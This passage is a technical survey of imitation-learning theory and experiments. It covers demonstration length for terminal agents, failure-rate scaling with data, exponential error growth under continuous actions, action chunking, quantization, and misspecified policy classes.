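Long demonstrations are expensive to train on, so it is useful to know whether the last part of each is worth including. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* trained Qwen3-8B on 59,407 demonstrations of computer-terminal tasks by DeepSeek-V3.2. It kept N fixed and cut every demonstration off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. Each resulting model then made eight attempts at every task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench:

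| Tokens kept | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved at least six times out of eight | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Training time in hours | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

The totals at 12K and 16K are nearly equal, but eleven tasks improved and thirteen got worse. Many of these changes are small enough to be chance. The improvements were largest where the agent has to recover from a failure. One task requires repairing a Fortran build that always fails at first, and successful attempts at it rose from two at 4K to seven at 16K. The early part of a demonstration seldom shows such repairs. However, the 16K model sometimes kept working after it had solved a problem and broke the solution.

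The paper explains the leveling-off with a bound that has two parts. Let K be the number of steps kept from a full episode of H steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's imitation loss over the whole episode exceeds the best possible loss by at most

B(K) + √2 · ΓM · √((C(K) + log(2/δ))/N).

B(K) accounts for leaving out the demonstration after step K. Many policies may fit the first K steps equally well, and B(K) is the excess loss of the worst of them over the whole episode. It falls to zero when K = H. C(K) is the logarithm of the number of policies that behave differently somewhere in the first K steps, so it never decreases as K grows. M is the largest possible loss per step, and Γ limits how much an error on the first K steps can grow over the full episode.

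Suppose a task has four phases, each with its own rule from a list of 1,000, and the loss is the share of wrong steps. Each phase adds 6.9 to C(K). With 1,000 demonstrations, δ = 5% and Γ = M = 1, the second part of the bound is 0.22 for three phases and 0.25 for four. If the phases are equally long, leaving out the last one adds 0.25 through B(K), which raises the whole bound from 0.25 to 0.47. If the last phase makes up only 1% of the episode, leaving it out adds 0.01, and the bound falls from 0.25 to 0.23.

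Yet training on the fourth phase would not hurt the learner in this example, because those data worsen only the guarantee and don't affect the rules it picks for the other three phases. The paper likewise cautions that its bound does not imply that the true error is lowest at an intermediate length, and that the bound concerns imitation loss, not success on tasks. A real network uses the same weights for every phase, so the late data could interfere with what it learns from the early data, but the bound does not describe this interference.

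The paper's control experiments suggest that the order of training also matters. A model that first trained on 8K tokens and then on all sufficiently long demonstrations at 16K succeeded 123 times, compared with 110 for a model trained at 16K from the start. The first model also made more passes through the data, which may account for some of the gain.

Another control supports the idea that longer supervision needs more demonstrations. The 16K model succeeded 111 times when the second stage used a random quarter of the long demonstrations and 122 times when it used three quarters. At 12K, the same increase in data raised the number of successes only from 116 to 118. The reported variation of about 2.5 successes comes from repeated evaluations, so it does not include variation between training runs.

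### How fast failure falls with N

If the expert always succeeds and success is worth 1, the performance gap is the learner's failure rate. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a failure rate proportional to 1/N is a straight line with slope −1, and one proportional to 1/√N is a line with slope −0.5. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted such lines to the failure rates of a simulated robot arm that learned only from successful demonstrations. They varied the required precision in each of three tasks.

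Two other studies report enough data to calculate a slope. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), a parcel-handling robot hand was tested over 100 episodes and succeeded in 27%, 44% and 100% of them after training on 50, 100 and 297 demonstrations. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter coding agent fixed 28.2% of the issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified after training on 500 demonstrations, and 40.2% after training on about 5,000.

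| Task | Slope | Factor in N that halves failures |
|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion, 10 mm clearance | −0.72 | 2.6 |
| Peg insertion, 4 mm clearance | −0.19 | 38 |
| Rolling a ball into a target, 200 mm radius | −0.50 | 4 |
| Rolling a ball into a target, 35 mm radius | −0.07 | 20,000 |
| Stacking blocks, 10 mm half-width | −0.26 | 14 |
| Stacking blocks, 4 mm half-width | −0.06 | 100,000 |
| Parcel handling, 50 to 100 demonstrations | −0.38 | 6 |
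| Fixing software issues, 500 to 5,000 demonstrations | −0.08 | 6,000 |

Most of these slopes are much shallower than −1. The larger factors are extrapolations far beyond the data and mainly indicate that more demonstrations of the same kind would hardly help.

The experiments break assumptions behind the 1/N guarantee, so their shallow slopes don't contradict it. In peg insertion and stacking, the expert is a script that knows the exact position of every object, while the learner sees only camera images and measurements of its own joints. The expert may therefore act differently in situations that look the same to the learner. Xu and colleagues found that a cautious script, which realigned the peg twice at the hole, was harder to learn from than a direct one, even though it succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm, compared with 50% for the direct script. The learner's network also has to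 be large enough. On the ball task, a line fitted the failures of a larger network almost perfectly (R² = 0.99) but those of a small network poorly (R² = 0.22).

The individual slopes are uncertain too. Xu and colleagues trained one network per data point and averaged the three best test results it reached during training, which somewhat inflates the success rates. *SWE-smith* provides only two points, and the expert models behind them may differ. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, warns that success rates on real robots usually come from tens or hundreds of trials, so the fitted exponents are imprecise.

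More data doesn't always improve performance. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) increased the data for a tabletop ball game from 80,000 to 5 million time steps. On held-out expert states, the policy went from predicting 44% of the variation in the expert's actions to predicting 67%, but in play it stayed about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert. The paper describes this as consistent with compounding error. The network, with two layers of 64 units, may also have been too small to represent the expert. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) tested three methods on five simulated tasks with five random seeds. More demonstrations often failed to raise the success rate and sometimes lowered it.

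*Physical AI* describes a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which success in new surroundings improved roughly as a power law in the number of environments and objects, while extra demonstrations in familiar environments stopped helping after a point. The difference between adding environments and adding demonstrations in the same environment resembles the difference between N and N × H. If test episodes differ only in the kitchen, a hundred demonstrations in one kitchen are closer to one independent example than to a hundred.

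*Skywork-SWE* (2025) trained a coding agent on up to 8,209 demonstrations, all successful attempts by models that had solved only about 4% to 20% of the tasks they tried. Such data overrepresent easy tasks, so they are not a random sample of the tasks that the agent later faces.

The time allowed at evaluation also affects the results. The *Skywork-SWE* agent fixed 28.2% of issues within 10 turns and 38.0% within 100. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026), policies trained on data from worse demonstrators scored lower on the robot task Square, mainly because they were slower, so a longer time limit removed most of the difference. On another task, Can, the same extension helped much less.

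### Why one curve does not reveal the worst-case rate

Even a perfectly measured slope describes only one task over one range of N. Suppose the machine with a rare fault mode has faults in 1% of shifts. The expected gap is then proportional to 0.99ᴺ, so the slope is about −0.1 at 10 demonstrations, −1 at 100 and −5 at 500. An experimenter could report almost any exponent by choosing the range. The slope also changes in the parcel task, from −0.38 between 50 and 100 demonstrations to about −2.5 between 100 and 297, if the true failure rate at 297 is 3.7%, the upper end of the 95% interval for no failures in 100 episodes. If the true rate is lower, the second slope is steeper.

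Improvement can be much slower when there are many rare situations. Suppose 10% of episodes each depend on one of 100 situations, each of which occurs in 1 in 1,000 episodes. Another 10% depend on situations ten times rarer, and another 10% on situations a hundred times rarer. If the learner fails whenever its demonstrations missed the situation, it fails in about 27% of episodes with 300 demonstrations, 18% with 3,000 and 8% with 30,000. Each of these tenfold increases in N lowers the failure rate by nine to ten percentage points.

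*Skywork-SWE* reports this kind of curve, with the share of fixed issues rising linearly in the logarithm of N. *SWE-Dev* (2025) instead found a nearly straight line for its coding agents when both accuracy and N are on logarithmic scales. Neither line can continue indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. In the example with rare situations, the expert is deterministic and the learner copies it perfectly wherever it has data, so the 1/N guarantee holds for every N. The failure rate eventually falls faster than 1/N, but only once the demonstrations cover most of the rarest situations.

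To reproduce the worst-case rate, an experiment would therefore have to make the critical situations rarer as N grows, as the lower-bound proofs do. To test the dependence on H, it would also have to keep the expert equally complex at every length. The Walker2d and BeamRider experiments did this, but the Dyck experiment did not.

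## Continuous actions and exponential error growth

A steering angle or motor torque can take any value in a range, so a learned policy almost never reproduces the expert's action exactly. If the expert turns the wheel by 3 degrees and the learner by 3.0001, they disagree, even if the difference has no practical effect. The trajectory-level bound for deterministic experts counts every episode with a disagreement as a failure, so with real-valued actions it usually can't rule out the worst possible performance.

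With continuous actions, more demonstrations do not ensure that a learner matches the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie give a one-step example in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. The expert's action is an unknown function, with slope at most 1, of a number between 0 and 1. From N exact examples, a learner can predict the action to within about 1/N, but its chance of predicting it exactly stays at zero. Randomizing the learner's policy doesn't help either. Cao and Xie (2026) point out in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that a policy with a continuous density picks the expert's exact action with probability zero. Its Hellinger distance from a deterministic expert is therefore as large as possible, however narrow the density.

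The alternative is to measure the distance between actions. The on-expert error is the total distance between the learner's and the expert's actions over an episode, measured on the expert's states. If a small change to one action changes the learner's remaining reward by at most B times the size of that change, the performance gap is at most B times the on-expert error. But B can grow quickly with H, because a small deviation may become larger at every step.

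### An error that grows by 5% per step

Suppose a machine has to move a part to the center of a track and hold it there. The correct first move is a complicated function of the starting situation. The expert lands exactly at position 0, while the learner misses by a small distance ε. From then on, the position x changes in one of two ways, where u is the action:

x′ = 1.05x + u or x′ = −1.05x + u.

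The expert knows which rule applies and could cancel any displacement in one step. But its part never leaves the center, so all its recorded actions after the first move are zero under both rules, and the demonstrations don't show which rule applies.

A smooth deterministic policy is approximately linear near the center, u ≈ kx. Each step then multiplies the displacement by k + 1.05 under one rule and by k − 1.05 under the other. For any k, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.05 or more.

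With ε = 0.001, the displacement reaches 0.13 after 100 steps and 1 after 142. Making the first move ten times as accurate delays reaching 1 by only 47 steps. If ε is 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, keeping the final displacement below 1 takes about 130 demonstrations for 100 steps, 17,000 for 200 steps and 300 million for 400 steps.

### Stable systems can fail too

This machine is difficult to control even without a learner, because displacements grow unless corrected. The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues instead covers systems that settle by themselves, where the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. If two runs start in different states and receive different actions, then after t steps their states differ by at most Cλᵗ times the initial difference, plus at most Cλᵗ⁻ʲ times the difference in actions at each earlier step j, where C is a constant and λ is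 below 1. The theorem requires this property, called incremental stability, both when the actions follow a fixed list (open loop) and when the expert reacts to the state while something disturbs its actions (closed loop).

The proof uses a pair of systems with two coordinates, x and y, and two actions, u and v. With one choice of its parameter, they are:

- **System 1:** x′ = 1.4x + 0.6y + u and y′ = −0.6x + 0.2y + v.
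- **System 2:** x′ = −0.9x + 0.6y + u and y′ = 0.2y + v.

With no action, both systems settle to zero. In system 1, a positive x pushes y down, and y then pulls x back.

The recorded episodes show only states with x = 0. There the expert chooses u = −0.6y in both systems, which cancels the effect of y on x and keeps x at zero. Near the origin, a smooth learner that copies this has u ≈ kx − 0.6y for some constant k, so x′ is (1.4 + k)x in system 1 and (k − 0.9)x in system 2. Displacements shrink in system 1 only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system 2 only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no k works for both. With the best compromise, k = −0.25, the size of x grows by 15% per step in either system, and an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

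Simchowitz and colleagues build a family of problems around such a pair, in which half of the episodes start with an action that the learner can only approximate. The expert and the dynamics are deterministic and smooth, and the reward at each step is bounded and changes gradually with the state and action. For any positive rational number α, there is a family of this kind with two properties:

- Some learner has an expected on-expert error of at most order N^(−α).
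- Every learner that returns a "simple" policy has, on at least one problem in the family, an expected gap of at least order 1.05ᴴ × N^(−α), or 1/(ML²) if that is smaller.

A simple policy depends only on the current state. Its average action changes smoothly with the state: L limits the rate of change, and M limits how quickly that rate changes. The policy may add random noise, but the noise must have the same distribution in every state. Ordinary neural networks with smooth activations meet these conditions, as do common Gaussian policies with a fixed variance.

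The theorem restricts the policy but not the method that produces it, so it applies to behavior cloning and to inverse reinforcement learning without interacting with the environment. It applies even to learners that are given the reward function, since all problems in the family share the same reward function. It does require that the learner not be given the dynamics, since the learner could use them to discard every policy that makes the system unstable.

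In simulations of such a system, a cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system settles by itself.

### When the dynamics are unstable

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if only the expert keeps the system stable, every offline learner, even one whose policy is random, abrupt or dependent on the whole history, has an expected gap of at least order 2ᴴ × N^(−α) on some problem, up to a constant cap. With α = 1 and a million demonstrations, this lower bound reaches the cap at about 20 steps.

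This theorem requires the state to have at least 8 log(2H) dimensions, which is 43 for H = 100. In one dimension, some policies that are not simple can get around the problem. On the machine with the track, for example, a learner can alternate between u = −1.05x and u = 1.05x. One of the first two corrections removes the displacement completely, and the displacement never exceeds 2.1ε before that. Two other such policies are to choose between the corrections at random, or to compare the first two positions to work out which rule applies.

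An intermediate result for stable dynamics covers policies whose noise varies with the state. Under mild conditions on the noise, the error either grows exponentially or shrinks with N more slowly than the on-expert error. The result uses a measure of the gap that gives more weight to large losses.

### Rare mistakes and constant small ones

These results are consistent with the horizon-independent guarantees for discrete actions. A learner with discrete actions can match the expert exactly for a whole episode, leaving no error to grow. If it makes a mistake in one episode out of 1,000, its gap is at most 0.001R, even if every mistake loses the episode's entire reward. A learner with real-valued actions makes a small error in nearly every episode. If that error is 0.001 and grows by 5% per step, it reaches about 1 after 142 steps, which puts nearly every episode at risk of failure.

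The theorem for a finite policy class also holds when actions are real numbers. If two smooth policies differ almost everywhere, a single recorded action is usually enough to tell them apart. The lower bounds use infinite classes, in which some policies are arbitrarily close to the expert without matching it. Foster and colleagues handle infinite classes by approximating every policy in log-probability, but any two different deterministic policies are infinitely far apart by that measure.

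The lower bounds also describe the worst case. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the simulated walker has real-valued controls, but its rescaled gap hardly changed with H.

### Keeping the learner stable

If the learner's own policy keeps the system stable, its errors fade instead of growing. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the gap is then at most (2 + L) × C/(1 − λ) times the on-expert error, with no factor of the horizon H. For L = 1, C = 1 and λ = 0.8, the multiplier is 15.

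Tu, Robey and colleagues had already derived a sample size from this idea in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021). They assume that the learner knows the dynamics and considers only policies that are as stable as the expert. They describe the degree of stability by a number a ≥ 1. When a = 1, the total deviation of the states over an episode is at most proportional to the total disturbance of the actions. For larger a, many small deviations can persist. For example, with a = 2 and a proportionality constant of 1, a total disturbance of 0.01 can cause 100 deviations of 0.01 each, for a total of 1.

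Let ε now be the largest acceptable distance between the learner's and the expert's actions, summed over one of the learner's own episodes. With q parameters in the policy, the number of demonstrations that Tu and colleagues need is of order

q × H^(2a(1 − 1/a²))/ε^(2a).

| Stability a | Demonstrations needed per parameter | Effect of doubling H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/ε² | None |
| 1.2 | H^0.73/ε^2.4 | 1.7 times as many |
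| 2 | H³/ε⁴ | 8 times as many |

They also give an example in which the constraint is necessary. A system doubles any displacement in two directions unless the policy corrects it, and only one episode in N starts with a displacement in the second direction. There is about a 37% chance that N demonstrations contain no such episode. A policy that does nothing in that direction then fits the data perfectly, but its expected total action error is at least 4(2ᴴ − 1)/N. For N = 1,000 and H = 20, that is about 4,200.

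However, this example would not produce an exponential performance gap. The learner fails in only one episode in N. If rewards are at most 1 per step, it loses at most H in that episode, so its expected gap is at most H/N. To get exponential growth with bounded rewards, Simchowitz and colleagues had to construct problems in which errors are common.

Tu and colleagues tested the effect of stability on a simulated ten-dimensional system, using 250 demonstrations of 100 steps each. As they made the expert's system less stable, the typical distance between the final states reached by behavior cloning and by the expert rose from 0.34 to 2.07. Adding a penalty for unstable behavior reduced these distances to 0.15 and 1.90. Enforcing stability everywhere is difficult in practice because it requires a mathematical certificate that holds across the whole operating region. On a linear system with such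 a certificate, enforcing stability made a small difference, and only when the expert was nearly unstable and data were scarce.

### Spreading the demonstrations

The machine with the track is hard to learn because the expert never shows how it corrects a displacement. If a disturbance moved the part to position 0.1, the expert would respond with either −0.105 or 0.105, and this one action would reveal the rule.

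Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the expert keeps the system stable, both policies are smooth, and the expert's states at every step after the first have a sufficiently smooth probability density, with little probability near the edge of the region it covers. If the on-expert error is small enough, ordinary behavior cloning then has a gap at most proportional to H times that error, plus a term that accounts for states near the edge. For ten state dimensions, H = 100, C = 1 and λ = 0.8, the factor in front of the error is at least 2 million, so the result is mainly useful for its dependence on H.

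Few experts produce such varied data on their own. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations. The system executes the noisy action, but the recording contains the action the expert intended. The learner thus sees the disturbed states and the right responses to them.

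Their guarantee assumes that the expert keeps the system stable and that the policies and dynamics are smooth, but the dynamics may be unstable without the expert. They measure errors by squared distances, capped at 1 per step for the learner's own episodes. Let σ be the size of the noise. If half of the demonstrations are noisy and σ is below a threshold that depends on the smoothness, the squared error on the learner's own episodes is at most of order

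(H/σ²) × the squared error on the mixed demonstrations.

This avoids the 2ᴴ lower bound because the demonstrations no longer come only from the undisturbed expert. Under a further condition on how the errors vary, the factor of H multiplies only the square of the error on the mixed demonstrations, so it matters little once that error is small.

The noise moves the state most in the directions where action errors have the largest effect. The learner most needs to see corrections in those directions, so the noise doesn't have to explore every direction. Clean demonstrations are also necessary. With noisy ones alone, the state drifts away from the expert's usual path, and Zhang and colleagues prove that an error of order σ⁴ can remain unless the number of demonstrations is exponentially large in the square root of the number of action dimensions.

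On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, noisy demonstrations improved behavior cloning about as much as DAgger did, even though they were all collected before training. More noise generally helped, up to a limit. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined performance.

These results weaken the case for querying the expert repeatedly, but they depend on disturbing the expert during the task. That is easy in a simulator but less attractive with a real car, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may not suit highly dexterous robots.

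### Executing several actions at once

Many robot policies use action chunking, in which the learner predicts several actions from one observation and executes them all before observing again. Zhang and colleagues show that this can prevent exponential error growth in a system that is stable in open loop. While the robot executes a chunk, it doesn't react to its own deviations, so their effect fades. The next prediction may amplify what is left, but errors still shrink overall if the chunk is long enough. Suppose the learner's reaction can amplify a deviation by a factor of 10, while an uncorrected deviation shrinks by 20% per step. A chunk of 11 steps is enough, because 10 × 0.8¹¹ is about 0.86. A factor of 100 would require only 21 steps.

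The theorem assumes that the chunks are the actions some policy would take in a stable but possibly inaccurate model of the system. Under this assumption, the learner's squared error on its own episodes is at most a constant times its squared error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The 1.05ᴴ lower bound does not apply to chunked policies because most of their actions depend on an earlier state, so they are not simple policies.

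Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 100 demonstrations of a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it, giving the policy full information about the state. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions predicted mattered less. The arm had a low-level controller that moved it to each requested position, which made the system stable in open loop. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking worked very badly there.

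Chunking may also succeed for other reasons. The experiments in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) suggest that in many settings the benefit comes from using older observations. A policy that chose every action from a delayed observation often did as well as a chunked one. Such a policy still reacts at every step, so the theorem about chunks does not cover it. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) describes another explanation, that chunks make up for missing information about the past, along with evidence that their advantage shrinks when the policy is given a longer history. Several of these mechanisms may operate together. But missing history can't explain the gains in the tool-hanging task, because the expert and the learner used only the current state.

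### Rounding actions to a finite set

Another option is to make the actions discrete. Many models that control robots from images and language divide each action dimension into bins and predict the bin, much as a language model predicts a word. The learner can then match the expert's rounded action exactly, so log loss works again. But rounding introduces an error of up to ε_q per action. More demonstrations cannot remove this error, and the system may amplify it.

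Cao and Xie analyze this under two conditions. The first is a version of incremental stability that allows random dynamics by comparing episodes with the same random disturbances. The second requires the learner's policy to be smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that a small change in the state may change the probabilities of its actions only slightly. A learner that has drifted a little then usually acts as it would have on the expert's path.

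Gaussian policies whose average action changes gradually satisfy the second condition, even after rounding. Deterministic policies generally don't, because a tiny change in the state can move an action into the next bin. For them, Cao and Xie use a weaker condition that ignores changes in the action smaller than a few times ε_q.

If the policy class contains the rounded expert, their bounds on the gap are, up to constants and the dependence on δ:

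- **Random experts:** H√(log|Π|/N) + H²ε_q.
- **Deterministic experts with regular bins:** H log|Π|/N, plus a rounding term that can be of order H² in the worst case but is of order Hε_q if feedback is weak enough.

Suppose the state deviates by at most G times the largest action error, and the unrounded policies change their action by at most L times the change in the state. The "weak enough" condition can hold whenever LG is below 1, which means an error shrinks each time it passes through the system and back through the policy.

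The choice of bins also matters. Some systems learn the set of representative actions from data and keep the average rounding error small on the expert's states. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth expert in which this average is of order ε_q, but the rounded expert loses a constant fraction of H. Rounding sends it into states where the rounding error is large, and more data does not help. Regular bins avoid this because their error is small for every action.

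They also propose a method that doesn't require a smooth policy. The learner fits a model of the dynamics, runs its policy in the model from the observed starting state, and then executes the resulting actions in the real system without looking. In an exponentially stable system, the gap is at most of order

H × (√((log|Π| + log|ℳ|)/N) + ε_q),

where |ℳ| is the number of candidate models. For H = 100 and ε_q = 0.001, this reduces the rounding term from 10 units to 0.1, leaving out constants. However, the model class must contain the true dynamics of the rounded system, and learning a model for a long episode may be harder than learning the policy.

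The matching lower bounds are of order H(1/N + ε_q) for deterministic experts and H(1/√N + ε_q) for random ones, the latter with probability at least 1/8. They hold even in stable systems with regular bins. The proofs cover only learners whose rule for each step uses data up to that step, which formally excludes a network that shares its parameters across an episode. The H/N lower bound of Foster and colleagues does not have this restriction.

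With H = 100 and ε_q = 0.001, the two parts of the bound for deterministic experts are equal at N = 1,000. Ignoring constants, increasing N to 100,000 would reduce the total only from 0.2 to 0.101 units. Using finer bins is then more efficient. For a policy that covers 20 situations, increasing the number of possible actions from 100 to 1,000 reduces the rounding error by a factor of ten and raises log|Π| from 92 to 138, so keeping the statistical part of the guarantee the same takes only about 50% more demonstrations.

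## When the learner cannot represent the expert

A small language model may be unable to copy a large one, and a robot may lack a sensor reading that its demonstrator relied on. In both cases the policy class is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the expert's policy, even though the demonstrations are correct. More demonstrations help the learner find the best policy in its class, but they can't remove the mismatch between that policy and the expert. How much the mismatch hurts performance, and whether the harm grows with the horizon H, depend partly on how one measures the mismatch.

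### Mismatch per step and per trajectory

Foster and colleagues compare two measures for a deterministic expert. If the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the expert's steps, behavior cloning with the 0-1 loss guarantees, up to constants,

gap ≤ RH × (log(|Π|/δ)/N + ε),

which is tight in general. If instead the chi-squared divergence between the expert's trajectories and the best policy's is at most χ, log-loss behavior cloning guarantees

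gap ≤ R × (log(|Π|/δ)/N + χ).

This divergence is the ratio of a trajectory's probability under the expert to its probability under the policy, averaged over the expert's trajectories, minus 1.

The trajectory-level bound has no explicit factor of H, but χ can grow with H. Suppose the best policy presses the right button with probability 99.99% in each minute of a 100-minute shift. Its error rate is 0.0001, so the mismatch adds 100 × 0.0001 × R = 0.01R to the per-step bound. The policy gets a whole shift right with probability about 0.99, so χ is about 1/0.99 − 1. The mismatch therefore adds about 0.01R to the trajectory-level bound as well.

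Both measures give loose bounds when the mistakes are concentrated in a few episodes. Suppose one shift in 1,000 starts in a fault mode, and the best policy presses the wrong button throughout those shifts but otherwise copies the expert. It loses at most 0.001R on average, but the per-step bound allows for a loss of 0.1R, and χ is infinite because the policy never produces the expert's trajectory in a faulty shift. The squared Hellinger distance D² is a much better measure here, at 0.002.

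### Why log loss can pick the wrong policy

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, therefore look for guarantees of the form

D²(learner, expert) ≤ C × D²(best policy, expert) + statistical error,

where the statistical error vanishes as N grows. For a deterministic expert, R times the left-hand side bounds the performance gap. The approximation ratio C shows how much worse than the best policy the learner may be even with unlimited data.

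For log-loss behavior cloning, C grows with H. For example, a learner might choose between two policies for 100-minute shifts. Policy A errs in every minute of the rare faulty shifts, while policy B errs only in the first minute of a different, more common kind of shift. When either policy errs, it gives the correct button a probability of 1%, and otherwise it copies the expert exactly.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
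|---|---|---|
| Share of shifts affected | 0.1% | 9% |
| Bad minutes in each affected shift | 100 | 1 |
| Average log loss per shift | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| D² from the expert | 0.002 | 0.16 |

With enough data, behavior cloning picks B because B has the lower log loss. If a wrong press ends all pay for the shift, B loses about 9% of the pay and A loses only 0.1%. The log loss counts all 100 bad minutes in a faulty shift, but the learner can lose that shift's pay only once.

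B is the better choice under KL divergence, since its divergence from the expert is 0.41, compared with 0.46 for A. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) point out in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that Xu, Yuan and Zhan's analysis of KL divergence gives log loss a constant approximation ratio. The same method on the same data can therefore have a constant ratio under one measure and a ratio of order H under another.

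Let W be the largest factor by which the expert's probability for an action exceeds a candidate policy's, which is 100 in the example. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, log loss achieves a ratio of order

C = H log W/δ.

If a policy gives zero probability to an action the expert takes, W is infinite. A single demonstration of that action then rules out the policy, however good the policy is elsewhere.

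The factor 1/δ comes from datasets that happen to contain a rare failure of the best policy. For H = 100 and W = 100, one failed episode can add 460 to that policy's total loss. In a dataset of 460 demonstrations, this can make the best policy look worse than a poor policy whose loss is almost 1 higher on every other demonstration. If the best policy fails in one episode out of 9,200, about 5% of datasets of this size contain a failure.

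Rohatgi and colleagues remove this factor by training several policies on separate parts of the data and choosing among them with a more robust test on the rest. If the learner also sees the expert's action probabilities, it can mix a small amount of them into each candidate's probabilities before taking logarithms, which replaces log W with log(HN). Neither change removes the factor of H.

### An estimator that counts each episode once

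The more robust test comes from the ρ-estimator, a method that statisticians developed for estimating distributions with a misspecified model. It compares every policy with every rival. If the rival makes a demonstration q times as probable as the policy does, that demonstration adds

(√q − 1)/(√q + 1)

to the score against the policy. This number always lies between −1 and 1. For q = 100 it is 0.82, and for q = 10²⁰⁰ it is practically 1, whereas the corresponding differences in log loss are 4.6 and 460. The estimator picks the policy whose score against its strongest rival is lowest. In the example, B's average score against A is about 0.07 per shift and A's against B is about −0.07, so the estimator picks A.

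Rohatgi and colleagues apply this to whole trajectories and prove that, up to constants,

D²(learner, expert) ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/N + D²(best policy, expert).

The approximation ratio is constant, and if the class does contain the expert, the guarantee matches that of behavior cloning. The method needs no queries and no knowledge of the dynamics.

The difficulty is computation. Comparing all pairs of policies takes on the order of |Π|²NH operations. This is manageable for 1,000 policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 100 steps, which require about 10¹¹ operations. But with a neural network, the learner would have to search for a policy and its strongest competing policy at the same time, using an objective that multiplies H probability ratios.

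A different loss for each step would not solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues consider any method that chooses its rule for step h from the expert's rules up to that step and its own earlier choices, which includes some interactive methods. Even if the method knows those expert rules exactly, its ratio is at least of order H in the worst case. But in the proof, the best policy's D² is only 2⁻ᴴ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 steps, and 100 times that is still negligible. It remains open whether every such method must lose a factor of H when the mismatch is large enough to matter, although the example with policies A and B shows that log loss can lose that factor.

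For a simple language model that scores each token by a weighted sum of known features, log loss with the fix for unlucky datasets runs in polynomial time and has a ratio of order H. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the hardness of learning parities with noise, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant ratio for this model, or even a ratio that is a power of log H. A ratio such as √H might still be possible. With only two possible tokens, an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens at a time reduces the ratio to order H/K, but the data and computation it needs grow very quickly with K.

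### When the expert rarely gives a usable answer

These guarantees have to hold for every reward function, so any difference from the expert counts as a possible loss. But a small model may reach the right answer by a longer route than a large one. Zhang and colleagues therefore analyze the reward itself. In their fine-tuning experiments, behavior cloning was sufficient when the learner could represent the expert. When it cannot, they show that offline imitation can require many demonstrations even in single-step problems, where mistakes cannot compound.

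Let C_E be the largest factor by which the best learner policy's probability for an answer exceeds the expert's. It is large when the expert rarely gives an answer that the learner needs. For rewards between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that every offline learner has, on some problem, an expected gap of at least order

min(1, C_E log|Π|/N).

The proof uses a problem like an exam with three possible answers to each question. Answer 1 is always right, but the learner cannot give it. One of the other two answers is also right, and which one varies from question to question. The expert gives answer 1 in 99% of cases and the other right answer in 1%, so C_E = 100. The expert and the best policy in the learner's class both score 100%.

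Suppose there are 20 rare questions, each with probability 1%, and one common question. Each of 10,000 demonstrations has a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing the usable answer to a given rare question. With probability 37%, none of them shows that answer, and the learner has to guess. Its expected gap from the rare questions is 20 × 1% × 37% × 1/2 = 3.7%. If the expert always gave the usable answer, 100 demonstrations would give the same expected gap.

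An interactive learner can answer a question and then query how likely the expert is to give that answer. On this exam, one reply per question is enough, because the expert never gives a wrong answer. After 10,000 episodes, the learner has almost certainly seen every rare question, so it scores 100%.

The interactive learner also receives the expert's probabilities, so this improvement is not due to interaction alone. If every demonstration included those probabilities for all three answers, one demonstration per question would be enough without any interaction.

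### Whether the expert's preferences match the reward

The expert's probabilities are not always a good guide for a learner that can't copy the expert. Zhang and colleagues consider a learner that tries to maximize the average of f(p), where p is the expert's probability for the learner's answer and f is a chosen increasing or truncated function, such as the logarithm. They split this signal into three parts:

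f(p) = α × reward + h + b.

Here b depends only on the question, and h contains the expert's other preferences, for example for short answers. Consider all policies whose average signal is within ε of the highest in the class. Suppose that none of them has an average h more than η above that of the policy with the highest reward. Then each of them earns a reward within

(ε + η)/α

of the highest reward in the class. To see this, subtract the average signals of the two policies. The part b cancels, so any loss of reward, multiplied by α, has to come from the allowed shortfall ε or from a higher h. On the exam, truncating p at 1/C_E makes the signal exactly the reward divided by C_E, so h and η are zero.

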